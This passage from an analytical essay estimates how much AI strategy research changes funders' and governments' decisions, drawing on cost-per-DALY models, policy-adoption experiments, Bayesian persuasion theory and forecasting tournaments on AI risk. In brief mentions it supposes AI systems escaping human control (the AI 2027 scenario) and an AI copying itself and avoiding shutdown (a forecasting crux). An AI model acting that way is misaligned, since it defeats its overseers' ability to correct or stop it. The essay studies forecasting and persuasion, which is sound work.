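The gain per dollar depends on 1/c₁ − 1/c₀, where c₀ and c₁ are the funder's costs per DALY averted before and after the change. Moving $1,000 from $20,000 to $250 per DALY averts 3.95 more DALYs. Moving $1,000 from $1,000 to $100 per DALY averts 9 more, over twice as many, even though it is a tenfold improvement rather than an eightyfold one. Once a funder's starting cost is several times the target, a higher starting cost adds little to the gain. A funder that started at $2,000 instead of $20,000 would still gain 3.5 DALYs per $1,000 from moving to $250.

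The formula also implies that advising a wasteful funder can avert more DALYs than advising an efficient one, if the wasteful funder's budget is large enough. Suppose a government agency spends $100 million a year at $1,000 per DALY, and research cuts that cost by 10%, to $900. The agency then averts about 11,100 more DALYs a year. Suppose other research halves the cost per DALY of an efficient foundation that spends $1 million a year, from $100 to $50. The foundation then averts 10,000 more.

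If two funders have equal budgets and improve by the same proportion, the more efficient one gains more. So the case for advising an inefficient funder has to rest on its size, the larger improvements it could make, or its greater willingness to change. In a comparison from animal welfare, Rethink Priorities finds that moving a funder from $20 to $10 per DALY costs about $1.64 in research for each DALY averted, while moving one from $6 to $5 costs about $2.46. Research for the less efficient funder costs less per DALY averted because that funder can halve its costs, while the other can cut them by only a sixth.

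For AI strategy, this is a reason to advise governments even when they respond weakly. But governments are not always the better choice, because the chance of reaching them, the chance that they act and the share of their budget they can redirect may all be much lower than for a funder.

### How many years of credit to claim

Most changes would have happened eventually without a particular report. Another group might have done the same research, or the funder might have worked it out alone. The model therefore counts only the benefit of making the change earlier, which is proportional to the number of years gained. In the $1,000 example, the cost is about $102 per DALY if the research brings the change forward by half a year, and about $10 if it brings it forward by five years.

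Rethink Priorities think both figures are possible, depending on the funder, and call this input extremely difficult to estimate. They warn against taking even a funder's own account of what it would have done literally. They suspect that many changes would have come within a year or two anyway, while a few would have taken ten or twenty years. If so, those few would account for much of the value of a research programme, and a typical project would be a poor guide to the average.

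The model assigns the same value to every year. That suits a health funder whose grants avert about the same number of DALYs each year, but decisions about AI can have deadlines. Suppose research leads a government to adopt a safety test in 2027 instead of 2029. If the first system that would fail the test arrives in 2028, adopting the test two years earlier is worth the full benefit of testing that system. If the system arrives in 2032, adopting the test earlier may be worth almost nothing. An estimate for AI therefore needs a forecast of when the decision will matter, as well as the number of years by which research brings it forward.

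### When the advice may be wrong

The model assumes that a change in the wrong direction loses as much as a change in the right direction gains. If the gain is *G*, the expected gain is

p · G − (1 − p) · G = (2p − 1) · G

With *p* at 99%, this is 98% of *G*, so the possibility of error makes almost no difference. With *p* at 50%, the expected gain is zero however large the funder is, and below 50% the research does harm on average. Applied to the $1,000 example, the formula gives these results:

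| Chance that the change is an improvement | 2p − 1 | Expected DALYs averted | Research cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 2,262 | $51 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 2,078 | $55 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1,385 | $83 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 462 | $249 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 231 | $498 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no benefit at any price |

The 99% is plausible for a move between health programmes whose costs differ tenfold. It is hard to defend for much AI strategy advice, where it may be unclear whether an intervention helps or harms. An adviser might honestly claim only 60% or 55%. The same project would then be worth about a fifth of its value at 99%, or about a tenth at 55%.

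Whether the research is still worth doing when the adviser is right 55% of the time depends on what else the money could buy. At $498 per DALY, it is a better use of money than the funder's own programme, which costs $1,000 per DALY, but far worse than giving the research budget to one of GiveWell's charities. The adviser in this example would have to be right about 75% of the time for the research to match a charity that costs $100 per DALY.

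Accuracy matters most when *p* is close to 50%. An increase from 55% to 60% doubles the value of the research, as much as doubling the funder's budget would. If an extra eight weeks of work on the $1,000 example achieved that increase, the project would cost about $184,000 instead of $115,000, but the cost per DALY would fall from $498 to $400. If *p* were already 99%, the extra weeks could add almost nothing. A group that works on questions of uncertain sign should therefore do more checking before it publicises a finding than a group that compares health charities.

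The assumption of equal gains and losses is too pessimistic for some health grants. The $20,000 funder averts only 13 DALYs with the affected money, so if it moved to a programme that did nothing, it would lose 13 DALYs, not 1,013. A recommendation that was right 60% of the time would then avert about 603 DALYs, rather than the 203 given by the formula. With AI, a wrong move can be much worse than a waste of money. For example, a policy meant to make one country's AI companies safer might give a less careful rival the lead. If a wrong move loses *L*, the advice helps on average only when *p* is above L / (G + L). If the possible harm is four times the possible gain, the adviser has to be right more than 80% of the time.

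### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious limitation for AI strategy is that it includes only one funder. Rethink Priorities say this assumption is false, because what one donor does affects what others do. Suppose the funder spending $1,000 per DALY moves its $256,500 to the programme that costs $100 per DALY. Another donor, who had planned to give the programme the same amount, sees that it no longer needs the money and spends it at $500 per DALY instead. The funder's move averts about 2,309 more DALYs, but the other donor's move averts 2,052 fewer, so the net gain is about 257, a ninth of the model's estimate. The model can also underestimate the gain, because donors sometimes follow one another. Governments and AI companies watch their rivals at least as closely as charitable donors watch each other.

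Switching programmes has costs, such as final grants to old recipients and staff for the new programme. A funder might also do better to invest its money and give later. The best opportunities to influence a funder are probably taken first, and improvements get harder to find as the funder's choices improve. The model assumes that the chance of finding a better programme doesn't depend on how good the current one is, which Rethink Priorities say is unrealistic. It also ignores risk aversion.

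The model works best for research that estimates an intervention's cost-effectiveness, which much AI strategy research does not do. A study of how soon AI systems might automate AI research could affect every grant a funder makes without recommending any of them. Rethink Priorities suggest comparing the cost-effectiveness of all the affected giving before and after such a study. This is reasonable in principle but requires a cost-effectiveness estimate for a whole portfolio of AI grants.

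Many of the inputs are guesses. Rethink Priorities single out two as important and hard to estimate, and one of these is the chance that the funder acts. They set it at 30% in their health examples and 99% in an animal welfare example.

### Brazilian mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured the chance that research changes a government's choice. Their experiment included 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Several trials had found that such letters get more people to pay. The other 937 mayors were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group a town was in phoned its officials and asked whether it used reminders.

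Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. In the control group, 31.7% of towns used reminders, and attending raised the chance that a town used them by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Averaged over all invited mayors, the effect is about 4 points, or one extra town using reminders for every 26 invitations.

The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. Estimates of how well the letters work were about 20% closer to the research finding in towns whose mayors had attended, and the change also appeared among tax officials who had not attended. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested how 764 municipal officials respond to evidence about early childhood programmes. On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards a study's result, and they gave more weight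 to larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session, so 10 points may be close to the most a single presentation can achieve. Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked as well. If so, the mayors would have been just as easily persuaded to adopt a bad policy.

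Replacing 30% with 10.3% in the $1,000 example raises the cost per DALY from $51 to $148. If the advice is also right only 55% of the time, the cost rises to about $1,450, which is worse than the programme the funder started with. A funder who commissioned the research would probably be more willing to act than a mayor at a convention, but these two modest changes to the inputs cut the value of the research almost thirtyfold.

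### American cities and their own trials

The mayors heard about research from elsewhere, whereas *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) covers governments that had tested a policy themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, which designs "nudges". These were mostly small changes to letters and emails meant to get people to do things like pay a bill on time. City staff helped design the trials, and the team tested only changes that a city could plausibly adopt. Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it had kept using the tested message and, if so, requested the current version.

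The cities had adopted 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made little difference to which ones they adopted. They adopted 25% of the nudges that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant positive effect. These percentages imply that 16 of the 20 adopted nudges, or 80%, had a positive effect, significant or not, compared with 78% of all the nudges tested. By that measure, the cities chose hardly better than a random draw would have. They adopted 38% of the nudges in the top third by effect size and 17% of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials that difference could be due to chance.

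Whether the city already sent the message made far more difference. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when a trial changed an existing letter or email, but kept a newly introduced message in only 6 of 52 cases (12%). The gap was just as large for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. The gap was 55 percentage points, while 118 forecasters, mostly academics, had expected 11.

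DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter has somebody to send it, so new wording goes out with the next batch, whereas a new letter needs somebody to take it on. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful nudges, the employees ranked support from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities improved the outcomes they were targeting by an average of 0.89 percentage points, compared with the 2.7 they would have achieved by adopting every effective nudge.

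The trials did not randomise which messages were new, so some unmeasured difference between departments could explain part of the gap. The overall rate is not unusual, though. DellaVigna and colleagues list other studies in which 24% of 41 innovations funded by the American aid agency USAID reached more than a million people, and China extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments nationwide.

If AI policy works similarly, a proposal to change a threshold in a company's existing safety policy has a much better chance of being adopted than an equally good proposal for a new agency. The weak response to results is a bigger problem for persuasion value, because if a government is about as likely to adopt a policy after bad results as after good ones, research can lead it to adopt more policies without choosing better ones.

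### AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027* has drawn more visible attention from people in power than most AI strategy research. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. In one ending, an international race leads to a catastrophic loss of human control. In the other, governments and companies coordinate to slow down and avert the immediate disaster.

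US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read AI 2027 and mentioned its warnings when discussing international coordination on AI. He also worried that a pause might put the United States behind China. Getting a vice president to discuss a pause at all could count as a large success for one piece of writing, though sceptics could reply that he still saw AI mainly as a race. Both remarks described his own views and did not commit the government to anything.

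Vance still sounded uneasy about AI in September 2026. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his tone with the Trump administration's support for deregulation and data centres. But he was uneasy about AI being treated as a person and about certain uses of it, not about the danger that *AI 2027* describes. His unease is weak evidence that the scenario changed his mind and no evidence that it changed a policy.

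Interest can also fade quickly. The columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo in an interview that the report had given him "two hours of thinking a lot of pretty dark thoughts". Then he set it aside, because he had a job and children to attend to. The report still affected what Douthat published, because he went on to give Kokotajlo a large audience. A busy minister might lose interest in the same way, without having a column in which to discuss the report.

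In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo reproduces his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He put the chance that companies automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Inviting him to testify was a small decision by somebody in government, and *AI 2027* may not have been the reason for it. He could also have been invited because he had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

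No larger decisions had followed by then. Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that earlier that month President Trump was still largely dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

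Even if Congress had acted, *AI 2027* would have shared the credit with more recent events. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) names the resignation of a researcher, Jacob Coxon, as the latest catalyst for lawmakers' demands. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward self-improving superintelligence without adequately addressing the risks. In the model, the scenario would get credit only for how much sooner it caused a law to pass, which could be years or weeks.

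The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), calls for slower AI research, more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. These proposals are specific enough that someone could later check whether a government or company adopted them. Two months of inaction in Congress is weak evidence about the plan's influence, since DellaVigna and colleagues checked for adoption two to six years after each trial.

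Forethought's claims to have influenced 80,000 Hours and a new venture capital fund are stronger evidence than remarks because they concern choices. But Forethought is reporting its own influence, whereas DellaVigna and colleagues asked the cities directly. Comparable evidence for AI strategy would be the earlier draft and final version of a lab's safety policy or a funder's budget, with an account from the people who made the change.

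A documented change could still be for the worse. *AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China that could end in disaster, and a government that fully believed it might respond by seeking an agreement with China or by trying harder to win. The scenario's dates are also uncertain. In December 2025 the forecasters wrote that AI research would probably take longer to automate than they first thought, and in April 2026 they moved back toward the original scenario. An official who rushed a policy through in 2025 because of the original dates, or shelved one that December because of the revision, would have acted on a forecast that changed within months.

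## How far evidence brings people who disagree together

Whether a funder or a government acts on research depends partly on how far the research moves its beliefs, which a sponsor can estimate in advance. A sponsor who reasons consistently cannot expect a study to move their own credence in a particular direction, but can expect it to move the credence of someone who disagrees with them towards the sponsor's view.

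### One's own credence and other people's

In the earlier example, the sponsor's credence is 0.9, the large funder's is 0.3, and the study is right 80% of the time. The sponsor gives their own credence a 0.74 chance of rising to 0.97 and a 0.26 chance of falling to 0.69. The likely small rise and the unlikely larger fall cancel out, so the average is still 0.9.

The same is true of anyone who follows Bayes' rule. For a claim *s* and possible findings *x*,

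Σₓ P(x) · P(s | x) = Σₓ P(x | s) · P(s) = P(s)

A quantity with this property is called a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. Informally, a person who expected a report to leave them more worried on average would already have a reason to be more worried.

The large funder's credence would rise to about 0.63 after a favourable finding and fall to about 0.10 after an unfavourable one. It thinks a favourable finding has a probability of only 0.38, so it expects its credence to average 0.3. But the sponsor thinks the probability is 0.74, so it expects the large funder's credence to rise to an average of 0.74 × 0.63 + 0.26 × 0.10, or about 0.49. By the same reasoning, the large funder expects the sponsor's credence to fall to an average of about 0.80.

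| | Sponsor's credence | Large funder's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| After a favourable finding | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| After an unfavourable finding | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Average after the study, as the sponsor expects | 0.90 | **0.49** |
| Average after the study, as the large funder expects | **0.80** | 0.30 |

The funders agree about how each of them would react to each finding. They disagree only about which finding is likely.

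### The general theorem

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose that A and B have different priors about some quantity and that A's average estimate, m_A, is lower than B's, m_B. Each knows the other's prior. They can see the result of either a better or a worse study, where "better" means that adding random errors to its results would reproduce the results of the worse one. Then

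m_A ≤ A's forecast of B's estimate after the better study ≤ A's forecast of B's estimate after the worse study ≤ m_B

So A expects any study to move B toward A's prior, and a better study to move B further, but A never expects B to move past it. B expects the same of A.

If the question has only two possible answers, as with a proposal that either helps or harms, the theorem holds without further conditions. If there are more than two, it has two further conditions. The ratio of B's probability to A's must never fall from the lowest possible answer to the highest. The study's possible findings must also be ordered so that a higher finding is always relatively stronger evidence for a higher answer.

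The condition on priors can easily fail. Suppose A and B are estimating how many years it will take to automate AI research, and the only possible answers are 2, 5 and 20. A assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 6.2 years. B thinks automation will come either very soon or very late, and assigns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, for an average of 7.7 years. A study will reveal only whether the answer is 2 years. A is 90% sure it isn't, and if so, B's average would rise to about 16 years. A therefore expects the study to move B's average from 7.7 to about 14.8 years, further from A's own. People who disagree about AI timelines may well have beliefs like these, so we can't always assume that evidence will bring them closer.

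In textbook cases, such as a normally distributed prior with normally distributed errors, the theorem takes a simple form. If *a* is the weight that B's updated estimate puts on the study, then A expects B's updated estimate to be

(1 − a) · m_B + a · m_A

A useless study has an *a* of 0 and leaves B's estimate unchanged. A conclusive study has an *a* of 1, and A expects it to move B's estimate all the way to A's prior.

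The same formula works for a yes-or-no question, but *a* depends on the listener. It equals the listener's average posterior if the claim is true, minus their average posterior if it is false. For the large funder, these averages are about 0.52 and 0.20, so *a* is 0.32. For the sponsor, they are about 0.92 and 0.75, so *a* is 0.17. The same study closes less of the gap when the sponsor is the listener because the sponsor's prior is closer to certainty.

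### Why both sides may overvalue a study

The sponsor gives a favourable finding a probability of 0.74, and the large funder gives an unfavourable one a probability of 0.62. These add up to 1.36, so at least one of them is too optimistic about being proved right. If each valued the study by how far they expected it to persuade the other, at least one would value it too highly. The sponsor's estimate of the study's persuasion value uses the 0.74, so it may be too high for this reason.

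An outsider with a credence of 0.6, halfway between the two, would expect the large funder's credence to rise to about 0.40 and the sponsor's to fall to about 0.85. A sponsor could ask such an outsider for an estimate before paying for research meant to persuade. One advantage of the shared optimism is that two opponents may both be happy to pay for the same study.

The gap between the two funders is now 0.60, and both expect the study to narrow it, the sponsor to 0.41 and the large funder to 0.50. Kartik and colleagues prove that both sides will expect a narrower gap whenever the theorem's conditions hold. The gap narrows only on average, though, and a particular finding can widen it. If two funders start at 0.6 and 0.9, an unfavourable finding from the same study leaves them at about 0.27 and 0.69, so their gap widens from 0.30 to 0.42 even though both have reasoned correctly from the same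 evidence.

The theorem also assumes that both parties agree on how accurate the study is and that neither treats the other's opinion as evidence. A funder who suspects that the sponsor chose a friendly researcher will change their view less than the formula implies, while one who respects the sponsor's judgement might shift towards the sponsor's view before the study begins.

### An experiment on predicting other people's beliefs

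In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested whether people expect evidence to work this way. In 2024 they recruited about 600 Americans online and showed them factual claims, such as that rhino horn consists of the same protein as hair and nails, or that more than 10% of the 2023 US federal budget went on foreign aid. Participants gave their credence in a claim, saw a signal about whether it was true, and gave a new credence. They knew whether the signal was right 65% or 90% of the time.

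In the main test, 202 participants gave their own credence in a statement, then learned what credence a group of earlier participants had started with and how accurate that group's signals were. They guessed the group's average credence after it had seen the signals, but did not see the signals themselves. Some participants, chosen at random, could win $10, and a more accurate guess improved their chances.

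When participants' initial credence was within 5 percentage points of the earlier group's average, they expected that average to stay about the same, as the theory predicts. When it was further away, they expected the average to move towards their own credence. This was true of both politically charged and neutral statements.

The accuracy of the signals made surprisingly little difference to how far participants expected them to close the gap. They expected signals that were 65% accurate to close it by an average of 12 percentage points, and signals that were 90% accurate to close it by 17. They expected a larger effect from the more accurate signals only when the two sides started more than about 34 points apart, and on political statements accuracy made essentially no difference.

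By Bayes' rule, the difference should be large. A signal that is right with probability *q* can be expected to close at most (2q − 1)² of the gap, which is 9% when the signal is 65% accurate and 64% when it is 90% accurate. Since no gap is wider than 100 points, nobody should expect a 65% signal to close more than 9 points. The participants expected 12 on average, so at least part of their error was expecting too much of weak evidence.

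Agranov and Detkova traced most of the weak response to how participants imagined others would react to a given signal. In another group, 198 people saw the signal before they guessed. Where Bayes' rule put two posteriors 10 points apart, people's actual posteriors were only about 6 points apart, and other people's guesses about them were only about 4 apart. Guesses that cluster around 50% can also look like movement towards someone on the other side of 50%, whatever the quality of the evidence.

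When participants who had claimed to be certain of an answer saw a signal against it, their median credence in that answer dropped from 100% to 80%, and the average dropped to 63%. This is encouraging for anyone trying to persuade people who claim to be certain, because under Bayes' rule a credence of 0% or 100% can never change.

A sponsor with these participants' instincts would overpay for weak studies meant to persuade and see little reason to fund better ones. That would be a mistake if the audience can tell the two apart, as the Brazilian officials in the earlier experiment could when they gave more weight to larger studies. The exact numbers may not carry over to AI policy, because the participants were answering trivia questions with known answers for small prizes.

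### Two attempts to settle a disagreement about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether people who disagree about AI can persuade each other. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert ended up with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%.

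Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that tested this. The follow-up used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

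Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics. Nine of these were superforecasters who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI, and most had been recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with a member of the other group in which the two summarised each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

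| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Almost all of the convergence came from the concerned side, and much of it had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, which was released shortly before the project began. Only one gave something like an argument about the main question, citing how often other species died out after humans appeared.

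Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median participant in each gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 an AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

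Some of the disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. A new report that makes a multi-step argument for AI risk will therefore be weak evidence to the sceptics, even if it is carefully reasoned.

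### Measuring how much a question would change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared these questions using two measures defined in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The institute calls one of them "value of information", although decision theorists usually use this term for a different quantity.

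Let *U* be the main question, here whether AI causes a catastrophe, and let *c* be a possible crux. The measure starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far a new credence *q* is from an old credence *p*:

KL(q ‖ p) = q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The institute's value of information is the average divergence that learning the answer to the crux would cause:

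VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U))

The maximum score is the score for learning the answer to *U* itself. Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn, so their maximum is low. McCaslin and colleagues therefore report each score as a percentage of the person's maximum. This percentage is the share of the person's uncertainty that the crux should remove.

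In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned person's credence in catastrophe is 25%. They think there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%, and if the event doesn't happen, it will rise to 29.7%. The question of whether the event will happen scores about 5% of the maximum. Suppose instead that a sceptic at 1% thinks a question has a 20% chance of a "yes", which would raise their credence to 3.37%, and that a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. That question would score about 9%. At least half of each group had a question that scored between 5% and 10% or better.

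The other measure, "value of discrimination", or VOD, is the amount by which two people should expect a crux to reduce their disagreement. Their current disagreement, D, combines what each would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right:

D = KL(P₁(U) ‖ P₂(U)) + KL(P₂(U) ‖ P₁(U))

Let D(c) be their disagreement if the crux happens and D(not c) their disagreement if it does not. Then

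VOD = D − [P*(c) · D(c) + P*(not c) · D(not c)]

The two people may disagree about how likely the crux is, so P* is a compromise, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. If one gives the crux odds of 1 to 4 and the other gives it even odds, the mean is 1 to 2, so P* is a third. VOD is negative if the crux should drive them further apart. Dividing VOD by D gives the share of the disagreement that the crux should remove.

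For the two funders, the compromise probability of a favourable finding is about 0.57. At that probability, the study should reduce the gap between their credences from 0.60 to about 0.45, giving a VOD of 25% of the maximum. This gap falls between the 0.41 that the sponsor expects and the 0.50 that the large funder expects. The compromise is useful because it doesn't rely on either funder's expectation of being proved right.

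Neither measure is decision value, because neither includes choices or payoffs. The study that is right 80% of the time would remove similar shares of two funders' uncertainty, about 22% for a funder at 0.9 and about 28% for a funder at 0.6, but its decision value is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. For a funder at 0.5, a study that is right 55% of the time removes less than 1% of the uncertainty, yet it has a decision value of 0.5 because any evidence can change a decision that close.

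VOD also differs from persuasion value. It counts a sceptic becoming worried the same as a worried person relaxing, but a sponsor who wants stricter AI rules would welcome the first change and regret the second. It includes any convergence, even if nobody's choice changes. The institute's measures still help in deciding which questions to study, since research that would change nobody's beliefs cannot persuade anyone.

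### How informative the best questions were

One of the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. The two funders' imaginary study would close five times as large a share.

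The score was low even though participants and staff had come up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. One reason was that the groups were uncertain about different things, so research that resolved one group's doubts would often leave the other's unchanged. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. Popular topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, did poorly with both groups.

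Each group also found it highly informative whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. A sponsor might therefore persuade more sceptics by convincing one respected sceptic than by sending a report to all of them.

McCaslin and colleagues tried a different way of finding good questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. It asked each of them for events, usually at three successive dates, that would substantially change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The answers formed "conditional trees", chains of events in which each event makes the next more or less likely. The researchers turned the trees into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated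 how much the answers to those questions would change their minds.

They compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular suitable questions about AI from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions.

| Question | Average share of uncertainty removed |
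|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| By 2030, do AI systems seriously restrict many people's rights or access to their money? | 3.55% |
| By 2030, does revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | 1.68% |
| Best question from the forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Asking experts what would change their minds therefore seems a much better way to choose research questions than going by popularity. But only eight people scored the questions, often very quickly, and they were relatively sceptical about AI risk. Their scores are also predictions of how they would react to the answers, which nobody can check until the answers come in. Even the best question would leave them with about 94% of their uncertainty, and its answer would be "yes" only if AI had already caused a disaster.

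### How the forecasts have fared

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%.

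These results favour the more worried group on the speed of AI progress, but they do much less to settle the argument about risk. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a participant's accuracy on these short-range questions and their view of any long-range risk. A sponsor therefore cannot use the record to tell sceptics that worried forecasters are more accurate.

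Participants in the adversarial collaboration had also said that progress on benchmarks would not change their minds much. A sceptic who already expects powerful AI by 2100, but thinks killing everyone would remain difficult, could see AI win a mathematics medal ten years earlier than expected without becoming much more worried about extinction.

The two sides agree more on harms short of extinction. Among the 22 participants in 2023, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would have at least one of several very bad effects within a thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or wellbeing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in a survey from May and June 2026, both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Because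 the questions were different, this does not show that the sides have converged since 2022.

### Arguments and demonstrations

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points. But the organisers chose them because they had stayed below 1% after months in the earlier tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. The result is therefore a good guide to how well-informed sceptics will react to another argument, but a poor one for predicting the reaction of a minister or foundation trustee who has never considered the question.

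Adversarial collaboration also often fails to change an opponent's mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), scholars who had completed such projects most often reported that they understood the problem better but that neither side had clearly won. The sample leaves out everyone who gave up, so the usual experience is probably worse.

People can change their minds in conversation when the facts can be checked and the other side addresses their particular reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI durably and substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Somebody who believes in a conspiracy may never have seen the evidence against it, whereas the participants in the AI debate had mostly seen the same evidence and drawn different conclusions from it.

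Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics would be more open to real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities. If so, a sponsor who wants to persuade them should pay for tests of AI systems rather than for essays. This inference is reasonable, with two qualifications. First, a sceptic who would become more worried after a successful demonstration must become less worried if years of testing produce none. The sceptic in the example, who starts at 1%, would fall to 0.41%. Second, a successful demonstration would more than triple that sceptic's estimate of the risk, to 3.37%, but leave it far below a concerned participant's 20%.

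The institute has since asked similar questions about biological risks, where AI abilities are easier to demonstrate. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. When asked to suppose that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median expert raised this estimate fivefold, to 1.5%.

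People may not react to real evidence the way they said they would when it was hypothetical. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues could compare beliefs before and after an actual experiment. The non-profit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use mid-2025 language models. Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted them.

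| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The models had not measurably helped, which surprised most of the forecasters. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved noticeably closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so the results may not fully explain the convergence.

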